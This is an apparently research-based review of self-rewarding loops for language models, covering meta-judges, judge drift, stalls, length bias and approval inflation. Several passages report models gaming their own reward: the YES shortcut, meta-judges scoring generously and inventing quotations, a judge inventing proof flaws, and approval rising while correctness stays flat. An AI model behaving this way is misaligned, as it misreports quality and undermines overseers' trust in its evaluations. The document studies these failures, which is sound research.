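A meta-judge that nearly always picks the higher mark trains the judge to give higher marks. The judge's average mark rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. This rise came from a change in the marking, since every version of the judge marked answers from the same seed model.

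Generous scoring does no direct harm in a DPO loop, which uses only the order of the scores. But the scale stops at five, so as scores approach the top, good and excellent answers receive nearly the same mark. The team lists this difficulty telling them apart among the method's limitations. The judge partly compensated by giving marks such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points. These finer marks separated some answers that would otherwise have tied, which may be why ties became rarer again in the second round.

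### A judge that audits its own reasoning

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *RECURSE*, with newer models and a narrower task. Their judge receives an answer and a list of criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one. The answers come from a pool of 16 models, and the method trains no generator, so it tests whether a judge can train itself without the rest of the self-rewarding loop.

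The judge makes eight attempts at each item, writing out its reasoning before its verdicts. A copy of the same model, the meta-judge, then reads each attempt in full and scores the quality of the judging from 0 to 4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the meta-judge receives the updated weights after every step. The reward uses no human labels.

The method compares each attempt with the other seven by subtracting the group's average from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 4 and four score 2, the first four get a value of +1 and the others −1. If all eight score 4, the judge learns nothing from that item. A meta-judge can therefore score too generously without causing harm, as long as it still gives better attempts higher scores.

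#### The YES shortcut

In the first version, both roles answered YES or NO. The judge said whether the answer met each criterion, the meta-judge said whether each of those verdicts was right, and the reward was the share of YES replies from the meta-judge. Because the two roles had the same weights, an update that made the judge more likely to write YES also made the meta-judge more likely to write it, and so raised the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as

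$$
S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,
$$

where $U$ is the real quality of the reasoning, $B$ is the model's general inclination to write YES, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Whenever $b$ is above zero, training can raise the reward through $B$ alone.

Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 and the judge's share of YES verdicts rose from 73% to 79%, but its accuracy improved by only 0.1 points. With the separate 0-to-4 scale for the meta-judge, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66, while the share of YES verdicts stayed at about 70% and accuracy improved by 6.3 points. Liu and colleagues claim that the new scale greatly weakens this shortcut, but not that it removes every shortcut.

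The drift in meta-rewarding seems related to the same problem. One model filled all three roles in that earlier method too, although *RECURSE* lists it as using an external frozen judge. Its judge gave marks and its meta-judge chose between two judgments, but the meta-judge still came to favour high marks almost always, so separate output formats are evidently not enough on their own to prevent the drift.

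#### How much the judges improved

The headline gains are 12.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B (from 60.8% to 73.7%), 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B-it (55.9% to 61.1%) and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B (73.1% to 77.0%). The team measured them on 100 prompts with criteria, which it had selected as difficult and people had checked. It also used this set to help choose which version of each judge to keep, so the other tests are better evidence. On those tests, the version of the 9B judge that the team kept, from step 130, made smaller but consistent gains.

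| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, human-checked | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (choosing between two answers) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with human ratings of summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

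The other two models also improved on all four outside tests in the lower rows. That is a firmer result than any in the meta-rewarding experiment, where the judge had no large and lasting advantage over the control on any measure.

The better judge was also useful for training a larger model. The team used the 9B judge, before and after its own training, to choose preference pairs for one round of DPO on the 27B model. The 27B model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 80.9% to 81.5% with the trained judge's choices but fell to 79.0% with the untrained judge's. The trained judge's choices also gave better results on two tests of following guidelines and procedures, by 1.6 and 1.8 points.

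### Why training still has to stop

As the last column of the table shows, the 9B judge kept improving on the difficult criteria (first row) between steps 130 and 200 but got worse on everything else. On three of the tests, it finished below where it had started.

To catch this, Liu and colleagues track the meta-judge as well as the judge. They combine the two in a validity index:

$$
V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}.
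$$

Here $A$ is the judge's accuracy on the human-checked set and $e$ is the meta-judge's average error, as a fraction of its four-point scale. The correct score for an attempt is four times the share of criteria that the judge got right. If the judge is right about two criteria out of four, the meta-judge should give 2, and a score of 3 is an error of 0.25. The meta-judge's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, either of which may be wrong, so the average error in that difference is at most $2e$.

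For the 9B model, the meta-judge's average error fell from 1.64 points to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32 by step 200. Combined with the accuracies in the table, these errors give an index of about 0.60 before training, 0.74 at step 130 and 0.70 at step 200. Accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising after the index peaked. If the team had chosen a judge by that accuracy alone, it would have kept the one from step 180, which beat the original model on only two of the four outside tests.

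The evidence for the index, and for a sharp decline, comes mainly from one run of one model. The index's 95% interval at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the later value, although the choice of checkpoint barely changed when the team left out a third of the prompts at a time. For Gemma, accuracy alone picked the same step as the index. The two other models declined much less by the end of their training, and the 27B model, which ran for only 75 steps, was still improving on RubricBench.

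Whichever formula is best, both of its parts require correct labels. The meta-judge's own scores cannot reveal that it is failing, because a failing meta-judge gives high scores. Liu and colleagues saw that late in training it gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, and sometimes invented quotations to justify the score. As in meta-rewarding, the scores clustered near the top of the scale, leaving little difference to learn from.

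### Does the meta-judge have to change with the judge?

A meta-judge that shares the judge's weights may drift, and freezing it might prevent that. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 9B model, using a frozen copy of the original model as the meta-judge in one run and the larger Qwen3.6-27B, also frozen, in another. A third run had no meta-judge and rewarded the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Each column below is one source of reward, and each cell gives the result at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

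| Test | Synchronized copy | Frozen copy | Frozen 27B model | Majority of own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria | 73.7% / 75.9% | 62.7% / 61.3% | 73.1% / 72.4% | 65.3% / 56.5% |
| HealthBench | 85.9% / 82.9% | 85.0% / 76.0% | 79.8% / 79.7% | 82.5% / 83.5% |
| RubricBench | 79.1% / 77.8% | 76.5% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 73.1% / 73.0% |
| CheckEval | 0.441 / 0.345 | 0.442 / 0.454 | 0.471 / 0.459 | 0.447 / 0.435 |

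The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the judge and meta-judge need to evolve together. The synchronized copy beat the frozen copy by 11 points on the difficult criteria, but the two were nearly level on HealthBench and CheckEval at their best checkpoints. The frozen 27B model came within a point of the synchronized copy on the difficult criteria, did better on RubricBench and CheckEval, and hardly declined by the end. Its one clear failure was on HealthBench, where the judge it trained fell below the original model. Chen and colleagues code the paper as not stating that the synchronized and frozen versions had equal budgets.

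A larger frozen meta-judge may thus be a reasonable alternative where one exists. For developers training the strongest available model, it doesn't.

### Does a meta-judge replace the outside anchor?

A meta-judge can remove human labels from the reward, but both methods still used them elsewhere. Meta-rewarding began with gradings that Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings. In *RECURSE*, deciding when to stop required people to check the labels for 100 prompts.

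Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) argue in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, that this dependence is hard to escape. They conclude that adding layers of model judges has limited value, because the models have similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true. They consider human judgment essential, especially for subtle questions and questions of value.

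This argument is right about shared errors, but consistency can help more than it implies. Suppose a judge gets 30 of every 100 criteria wrong. On 20 of them it makes slips in only some attempts, and on the other 10 it has a misconception that leads it wrong every time. A meta-judge with the same misconceptions can still spot the slips and reward the attempts that avoid them, which could raise accuracy from 70% towards 90%. It can't fix the other 10, and it may reward confident reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict. If so, a judge's self-training should help for a while and then stop helping, which is roughly what happened in *RECURSE*. The weak results from majority voting suggest that reading the reasoning catches slips that a simple vote misses.

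In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a meta-judge directly on human ratings. They had first trained a judge to mark proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using human experts' marks as the standard. They noticed that the judge could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right mark and inventing the flaws. So they had experts rate the judge's written analyses too, trained the meta-judge on those ratings, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-judge's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the marks stayed the same.

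Training with the meta-judge therefore improved the judge's reasons but not its verdicts. Even the improvement in reasons should be read with some caution, because the same meta-judge supplied the reward and measured the gain. In Chen and colleagues' formula, $\lambda$ is close to 1 here.

The larger benefit came later, when the team used the meta-judge to label new proofs. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the meta-judge checks every fault it reports. If enough analyses agree on the lowest mark and pass that check, the proof receives that mark. If the meta-judge confirms no faults, the proof receives full marks. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert opinion.

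Here the outside check is on judgments instead of answers, which saves labour. Checking a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one in a long proof, and the team found that models also learn to do it from fewer examples. But the meta-judge still depends on the expert ratings, which cover the kinds of mistake the judge was making when the experts rated it. As the generator improves and its errors become subtler, somebody has to check that the ratings still apply.

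In Chen and colleagues' audit, 90 studies describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 14 of these let the system change its own evaluator, grading criteria or tests. Eight of the 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes, so their internal scores could rise solely because the marking got easier.

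## When a loop stalls after a few rounds, is the judge to blame?

The judge is to blame in some loops. Small models are often poor judges from the start, and some loops that stalled or collapsed when the model judged itself did much better with an outside judge. But a stall can also have other causes. Wang and colleagues raised a generator's win rate by half by changing which answers went into the training pairs, without improving its judge.

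### What a stall looks like

In an early example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a self-rewarding loop as a baseline for their own method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. On a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.30% after one round, 21.80% after two and 16.86% after three, lower than before the loop began. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose in the first round and fell in the next two.

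Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw a similar decline with Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Wang and colleagues' loop stopped making clear progress on Qwen2.5-7B after the second round, at least by the length-controlled measure.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B (Chen and colleagues)** | | | | | |
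| Length-controlled win rate | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% | not run |
| Raw win rate | 15.50% | 21.31% | 22.42% | 19.78% | not run |
| **Zephyr-7B (Chen and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Length-controlled win rate | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% | not run |
| Raw win rate | 10.71% | 17.81% | 17.89% | 17.23% | not run |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct (Zhou and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% | not run |
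| Raw win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% | not run |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (Wang and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Length-controlled win rate | 11.45% | 19.82% | 21.66% | 20.24% | 21.53% |
| Raw win rate | 7.70% | 12.92% | 15.53% | 15.65% | 18.14% |

Researchers have proposed different causes for these stalls. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round hurt their loop. Wang and colleagues think the answers become too alike. Zhou and colleagues point to unreliable judging and a preference for longer answers. In *RLSR* (2025), a model that judged its own solutions to integration problems levelled off at 43%, which the paper attributes to the frozen judge. A win rate that stops rising fits all of these explanations, but other measurements could distinguish them.

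| Explanation | What it predicts | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is inaccurate or has stopped improving | Answers still differ in quality, but the judge orders them badly | Judge accuracy on the current generator's answers, or a rerun of the stalled round with a better judge |
| The answers are too alike | Even an excellent judge finds little to choose between them | The spread of outside scores across all the answers to a prompt |
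| The loop has drifted towards length | Answers lengthen and the raw win rate holds up while the length-controlled rate falls | Both win rates, and how often the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers |
| The loop has used up its prompts | Progress resumes on new prompts with the same judge | A rerun of the stalled round on new prompts |

### Why near-identical answers teach nothing

In Wang and colleagues' loop on Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from every round, so changes in how the model itself graded answers could not directly affect the scores. The model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers also became more similar.

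The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model's weights, shows why this matters:

$$
\nabla L = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log p(y_w) - \nabla \log p(y_l)\bigr], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}.
$$

At the start of a round, $m$ is zero, so the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is one half for every pair, however similar the answers are. The bracket contains the push towards the chosen answer minus the push towards the rejected one. If the answers are nearly the same, the pushes nearly cancel. If each push is an arrow of length 1, their difference has length 1 when they point 60 degrees apart, but only 0.17 when they point 10 degrees apart.

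Ranking the two answers correctly does not help, because swapping their labels only reverses the sign of the bracketed term, which is already close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers.

The proof covers only pairs of answers that the model represents in nearly the same way. Answers of equal quality can fall outside it, since two equally good essays can have little wording in common. Training on such a pair still changes the model, but in a direction that has little to do with quality. *CREAM* emphasizes that forcing a choice between two equally good answers adds noise to the training data.

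The signal did not vanish in practice either, since the Llama loop's length-controlled win rate still rose from 17.54% to 19.92% in the fourth round. Optimizers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients by rescaling them, so weaker gradients do not necessarily mean smaller updates.

#### The gap also depends on the judge

The ninefold fall could also have come from the model's own judge getting worse. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, but the model's judge decided which were chosen and which were rejected. If that judge had started to choose at random, the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers would have fallen to zero, even if the answers were as varied as ever.

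A formula in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) helps to separate the two possibilities. Suppose each answer is either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). Let $q$ be the share of pairs with one of each, and $a$ the judge's accuracy on those pairs. Rearranged for a training pair, the formula gives

$$
\text{average quality of chosen} - \text{average quality of rejected} = q\,(2a-1).
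$$

If 72% of pairs are mixed and the judge is right on 75% of them, the difference is 0.36. It would fall to 0.04 if the mixed share dropped to 8% and the judge stayed the same, or if the mixed share stayed at 72% and the judge's accuracy dropped to about 53%.

The representations grew more similar, which favours the first possibility, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy. Scores for all seven answers to each prompt, not just the two that the judge selected, would have shown how much variety remained.

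Ties in the judge's scores are ambiguous in the same way. In *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), a Llama-3 model graded answers from 1 to 10, and 42.78% of pairs tied. When the same model instead described what each answer lacked, and the score came from comparing that description with the answer's text, only 2.00% tied. Many of the original ties therefore came from the coarse scale rather than from identical answers, although the study did not check whether the finer scores were more accurate.

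### A remedy that leaves the judge alone

Wang and colleagues' method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, widens the difference between the two answers by taking them from different stages of training. In each round:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected one if it scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise the current model's worst takes that place.
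3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, a preview of the next generation. It writes seven more answers, which the current model also scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it replaces it.
4. The current model, not the temporary one, then trains on the improved pairs.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains two models, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the ordinary loop. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method had a raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for the ordinary loop.

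| Model | Length-controlled, ordinary | Length-controlled, temporal | Raw, ordinary | Raw, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.37% | 3.41% | 3.42% | 8.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.92% | 27.94% | 19.69% | 29.44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.57% | 38.70% | 32.91% | 33.66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.53% | 34.01% | 18.14% | 35.90% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.48% | 30.58% | 27.58% | 35.16% |

The Qwen result is the most relevant because that model's ordinary loop had levelled off on the length-controlled measure. The new pairs raised that measure by 12 points with the same model judging. On the 3B model, neither method raised the length-controlled rate by even half a point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a self-rewarding loop that already works at least a little.

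Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. Without the temporary model, Llama 3.1 8B reached a raw win rate of 29.06% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.73% after four rounds.

These results show that a loop can stall while its judge is still good enough to support further progress, but not that the judge was accurate. Answers further apart in quality are easier to rank, so the method probably reduces judging errors without making the judge more skilful. It also relies less on the judge, because the chosen answer always comes from the current or temporary model and the rejected one may come from the initial model. As long as later models write better answers, many pairs will be ordered correctly even if the judge's scores are poor.

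### What happens with a better judge

Three studies each ran the same loop with the model as its own judge and with an outside judge. Zhou and colleagues used Skywork-Reward, a specialized reward model. Wang and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of AutoJ, a model trained to judge. *CREAM* used a reward model together with the known answers to the training questions, so its outside judge also tied the training to outside information. *CREAM* reports average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks, while the other two studies report length-controlled win rates.

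| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B (Zhou and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Own judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | not run |
| Outside judge | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | not run |
| **Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| Own judge | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Outside judge | 8.73% | 14.59% | 19.42% | 21.43% | 19.59% |
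| **Llama-2 (*CREAM*)** | | | | | |
| Own judge | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% | not run | not run |
| Outside judge | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% | not run | not run |
| **Llama-3 (*CREAM*)** | | | | | |
| Own judge | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | not run | not run |
| Outside judge | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% | not run | not run |

For Mistral-7B and Llama-2, the judge was clearly a large part of the problem, since both loops failed with their own judge and improved with an outside one. The judge's role is less clear for the two Llama-3-generation models, which did better at first with an outside judge and then slipped in the last round. In *CREAM*, almost all of that slip came from one mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 80.82% to 76.04%.

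Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's own judge may add little when a stronger one is available. Their raw win rates support this, since the outside judge raised the final rate from 19.69% to 28.94%. But the length-controlled rates ended level, so much of the apparent advantage may have come from longer responses.

Even where the outside judge helped, the comparison does not show that the model's own judge fell behind, because that judge may have been weak from the start. Zhou and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench, leaving out ties, and found accuracies of only about 50% for Mistral-7B, which is chance level, and 60% for its Instruct version. All three studies also replaced the judge from the first round. Replacing it only once the loop had stalled, with the same generator and prompts, would test more directly whether the judge caused the stall.

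### Did the judge get worse during the loop?

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a judge before and after training on the same 15,000 pairs of arguments, which people had already rated. They counted a verdict only if the judge gave it with the arguments in both orders. They trained a Gemma-4 4B model to argue about moral dilemmas, using its own comparisons of its arguments as the reward. The judge shared the generator's weights and changed at every training step.

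On pairs that the judge could decide both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of pairs it could not decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because it changed its verdict when the arguments swapped places. Accuracy on decided pairs alone would not have shown this decline. In a DPO loop that discards undecided pairs, the decline would leave about a fifth fewer pairs for training.

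The same test shows why a larger judge may not help once a loop's answers have become too similar. On pairs that people rated almost equally, the original 4B judge was right 55.0% of the time and a 31B judge 57.1%. On pairs where people's preference was strongest, the 4B judge was right 93.3% of the time and the 31B judge 95.0%.

In weaker models, the judge can be unstable from one round to the next. *CREAM* had successive versions of a Llama-3 model in the plain loop rank the same five answers by how much more likely training had made each one, not by a grading prompt. Kendall's τ between the rankings was −0.22 in the first comparison and −0.08 in the second. The versions agreed on both the best and the worst answer 3% of the time in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with 5% expected by chance.

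Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of judging within one model: its prompted grades and the same likelihood-based measure. The two disagreed on about half the new pairs in every round. If the judges have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they agree with probability

$$
\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2b-1).
$$

If two judges make independent errors, they agree on half of the pairs only if at least one of them performs at chance. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but the result fits the prompted judge's low accuracy on RewardBench. When Zhou and colleagues trained the two judges to agree and kept only the pairs on which they did, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose in all three rounds, from 10.81% to 24.92%.

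Judging accuracy and variety in answers can also decline together. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B judged mathematics answers less accurately as training went on. It also reports signs that models were losing variety, since their chance of getting at least one correct answer rose when they had a few attempts but fell slightly when they had many.

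Poor judging may even cause the loss of variety, so finding that answers have grown alike doesn't rule out the judge as the source of the problem. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) tracked Self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's outputs overlap in wording. Self-BLEU rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when the training solutions weren't checked, but it was only 0.35 after five rounds with checks on the reasoning.

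Researchers can separate a change in the judge from a change in the answers by having old and new judges score the same answers. At each checkpoint, Lin and colleagues compared the initial judge's predictions with the latest version's on the same tested proposals. Researchers could make the same comparison in a self-rewarding loop, using known answers or human labels.

### When length takes over

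Mistral-7B-Instruct shows the clearest signs of drifting towards longer answers. Between the first and third rounds, its answers grew by half, from 1,916 to 2,871 on AlpacaEval's length measure. Its raw win rate rose by 2.4 points but its length-controlled rate fell by 2.7, so the stall is visible only in the length-controlled rate.

Answers can grow longer without the loop stalling, though. With the base version of Mistral-7B, answers grew by 24% under the model's own judge and by 37% under the outside judge, yet only the loop with the outside judge made lasting progress. Length also cannot fully explain the late drop of 2.6 points in raw win rate in Chen and colleagues' Llama-3 loop, because their judge's training pairs were already about as balanced in length as a length penalty could make them.

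A judge's small preference for length can become important as answers grow more alike in quality, even if the judge does not change. Suppose a judge scores each answer by adding its quality to a bonus for length, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. If the standard deviation of quality is four times that of the bonus, the judge picks the better of two answers 92% of the time and the longer one 58% of the time. If the standard deviation of quality then falls to a ninth of what it was and the bonus varies as much as before, the judge picks the better answer 63% of the time and the longer one 87% of the time.

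In such a loop, similar answers, a length bias and falling judge accuracy would all appear together.

### Do the prompts run out?

Chen and colleagues used the same set of prompts in every round and suggested that changing the set might prevent the third-round drop, but they did not test this. Results with their own method, which replaces the grading prompt with the likelihood-based measure, also fell in the third round, from 27.55% to 20.61% on Llama-3 and from 20.71% to 14.02% on Zephyr. The drop came in the same round under two different ways of judging, which suggests a shared cause, possibly the prompts.

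Zhou and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. They drew a new sample of 4,000 prompts each round, and their loop with the likelihood-based measure was still improving in the third round, at 14.15%. But the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. For example, Chen and colleagues started from models already trained with DPO and used more than twice as many pairs per round.

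New prompts are evidently not enough to prevent a stall. Mistral-7B-Instruct declined despite a new sample of prompts each round, and the Qwen loop levelled off even though Wang and colleagues divided their prompts between rounds. *CREAM* also divided its prompts, and its Llama-2 loop still collapsed.

More varied prompts may still help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding self-generated pairs, which it attributes to repetition and judging errors. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) largely removes judging errors by checking programs with a formal verifier, which proves whether code meets its specification. Its model still learned less when it practised on less varied problems.

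## Can the judge's approval rise while correctness stays flat?

The judge's approval can rise while correctness stays flat, even when the judge and the generator are the same model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. When training merely stops improving the model, the judge's approval need not rise.

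Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by not letting the model reason before it answered. The effect was much smaller with normal reasoning. Other researchers have since seen approval and correctness diverge under frozen judges, though some have also improved models by training them on a judge's approval.

### How approval rose without accuracy

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B on the word problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. It then scored each answer between 0 and 1, seeing only the problem and the answer. A score of at least 0.5 counted as approval. An approved answer and a rejected answer to the same problem made a training pair for DPO. Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

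To test whether the judge's approvals tracked correctness, Zhou compared the model's final answers with the known answers on 1,319 test problems. The judge did not see this comparison, and training did not use it. The answers are whole numbers, so checking for an exact match leaves little ambiguity about which are correct.

Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its approval rate is then $ct + (1-c)f$. Subtracting $c$ gives the judge–truth gap:

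$$
\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-c)\,f - c\,(1-t).
$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. These errors can cancel, so a judge can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero.

In the run of Zhou's experiment with the most detailed results, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The judge accepted wrong answers on roughly 515 of every 1,000 test problems before training and roughly 720 after.

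The training pairs help to explain this. Before training, about 72% of the answers that the judge accepted on the test problems were wrong, so the preferred answer in most training pairs was probably wrong too. A pair of wrong answers can teach the model whatever made one pass and the other fail, but not how to calculate correctly. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out. They contained arithmetic mistakes but no obvious trick.

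The judge might also have become more lenient, since it was the model being trained. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge mark the new answers. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers the copy accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so most of the change was in the answers.

### The limit set by accuracy

Since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and the second term of the formula is never negative, the gap is at most $1-c$. Approval can overstate accuracy by up to 80 points if 20% of answers are correct, but by at most 10 if 90% are. This bound holds for any judge because approval can't exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The useful finding is how close the loop came to the bound.

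| Qwen3 model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, mathematics, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

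In the first two rows, Zhou lowered accuracy without changing the task by turning off the model's thinking mode and requiring a fixed answer format. When the models could reason normally, they answered 76% to 88% of the problems correctly and the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 points. A developer training them in the usual way would not have seen anything close to the headline result.

Most of the final gap between the judge's approval and correctness existed before the two rounds of training. The judge was already approving 71.6% of answers when 20.9% were correct, a gap of 50.7 points. The two rounds widened it by about 23 points.

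Still, normal reasoning didn't make the judge reliable. After training, the 4B judge in the third row still accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. On harder tasks, a large gap appeared even when reasoning wasn't suppressed. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its approval rate exceeded its success rate by 27.5 points before any training. When Zhou selected the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16 for each problem, the gap reached 59 points, up from 20 with a single attempt, while the share of programs that passed their tests went from 27% to 29%. Developers often want to train a model on problems it usually gets wrong, where approval can overstate correctness most.

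The outcome also varied between models and between runs. Zhou ran the loop five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. Llama-3.1-8B, which had accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, showed a weaker version of the effect.

### What happened with true labels and with other judges

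As a control, Zhou ran the loop with true correctness as the reward instead of the judge's verdicts. Training on the verdicts raised the judge's approval by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on true correctness raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between approval and accuracy by less than 1 point.

The control shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO alone. But even with perfect labels, accuracy rose only 3 points. Over two short rounds under these conditions, a better judge would have prevented the false approvals without making the model much more accurate at mathematics.

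Zhou also had models that took no part in the training mark the 4B generator's answers from before and after the loop. These judges, too, accepted wrong answers as correct.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
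| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimous | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose the least, by 9 points, but its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%. It therefore lost most of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

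Requiring three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. After training, they unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, instead of about 47%. Making unanimous approval the training reward was worse, with unanimous acceptance of wrong answers rising from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

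Zhou suspected that seeing a finished answer made the judge more likely to accept it. When told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the generator's answer as approved only if they matched. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the generator's answer throughout.

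Under the new rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge arrives at the same wrong number. If the judge solves a share $s$ of the problems by itself, then

$$
f \le 1 - s.
$$

The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, provided its own answer doesn't depend on the one it is shown. The actual figure was lower because two solvers who both go wrong often get different numbers. If a judge supposedly solves each problem itself but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, its answers evidently do depend on the ones it is shown.

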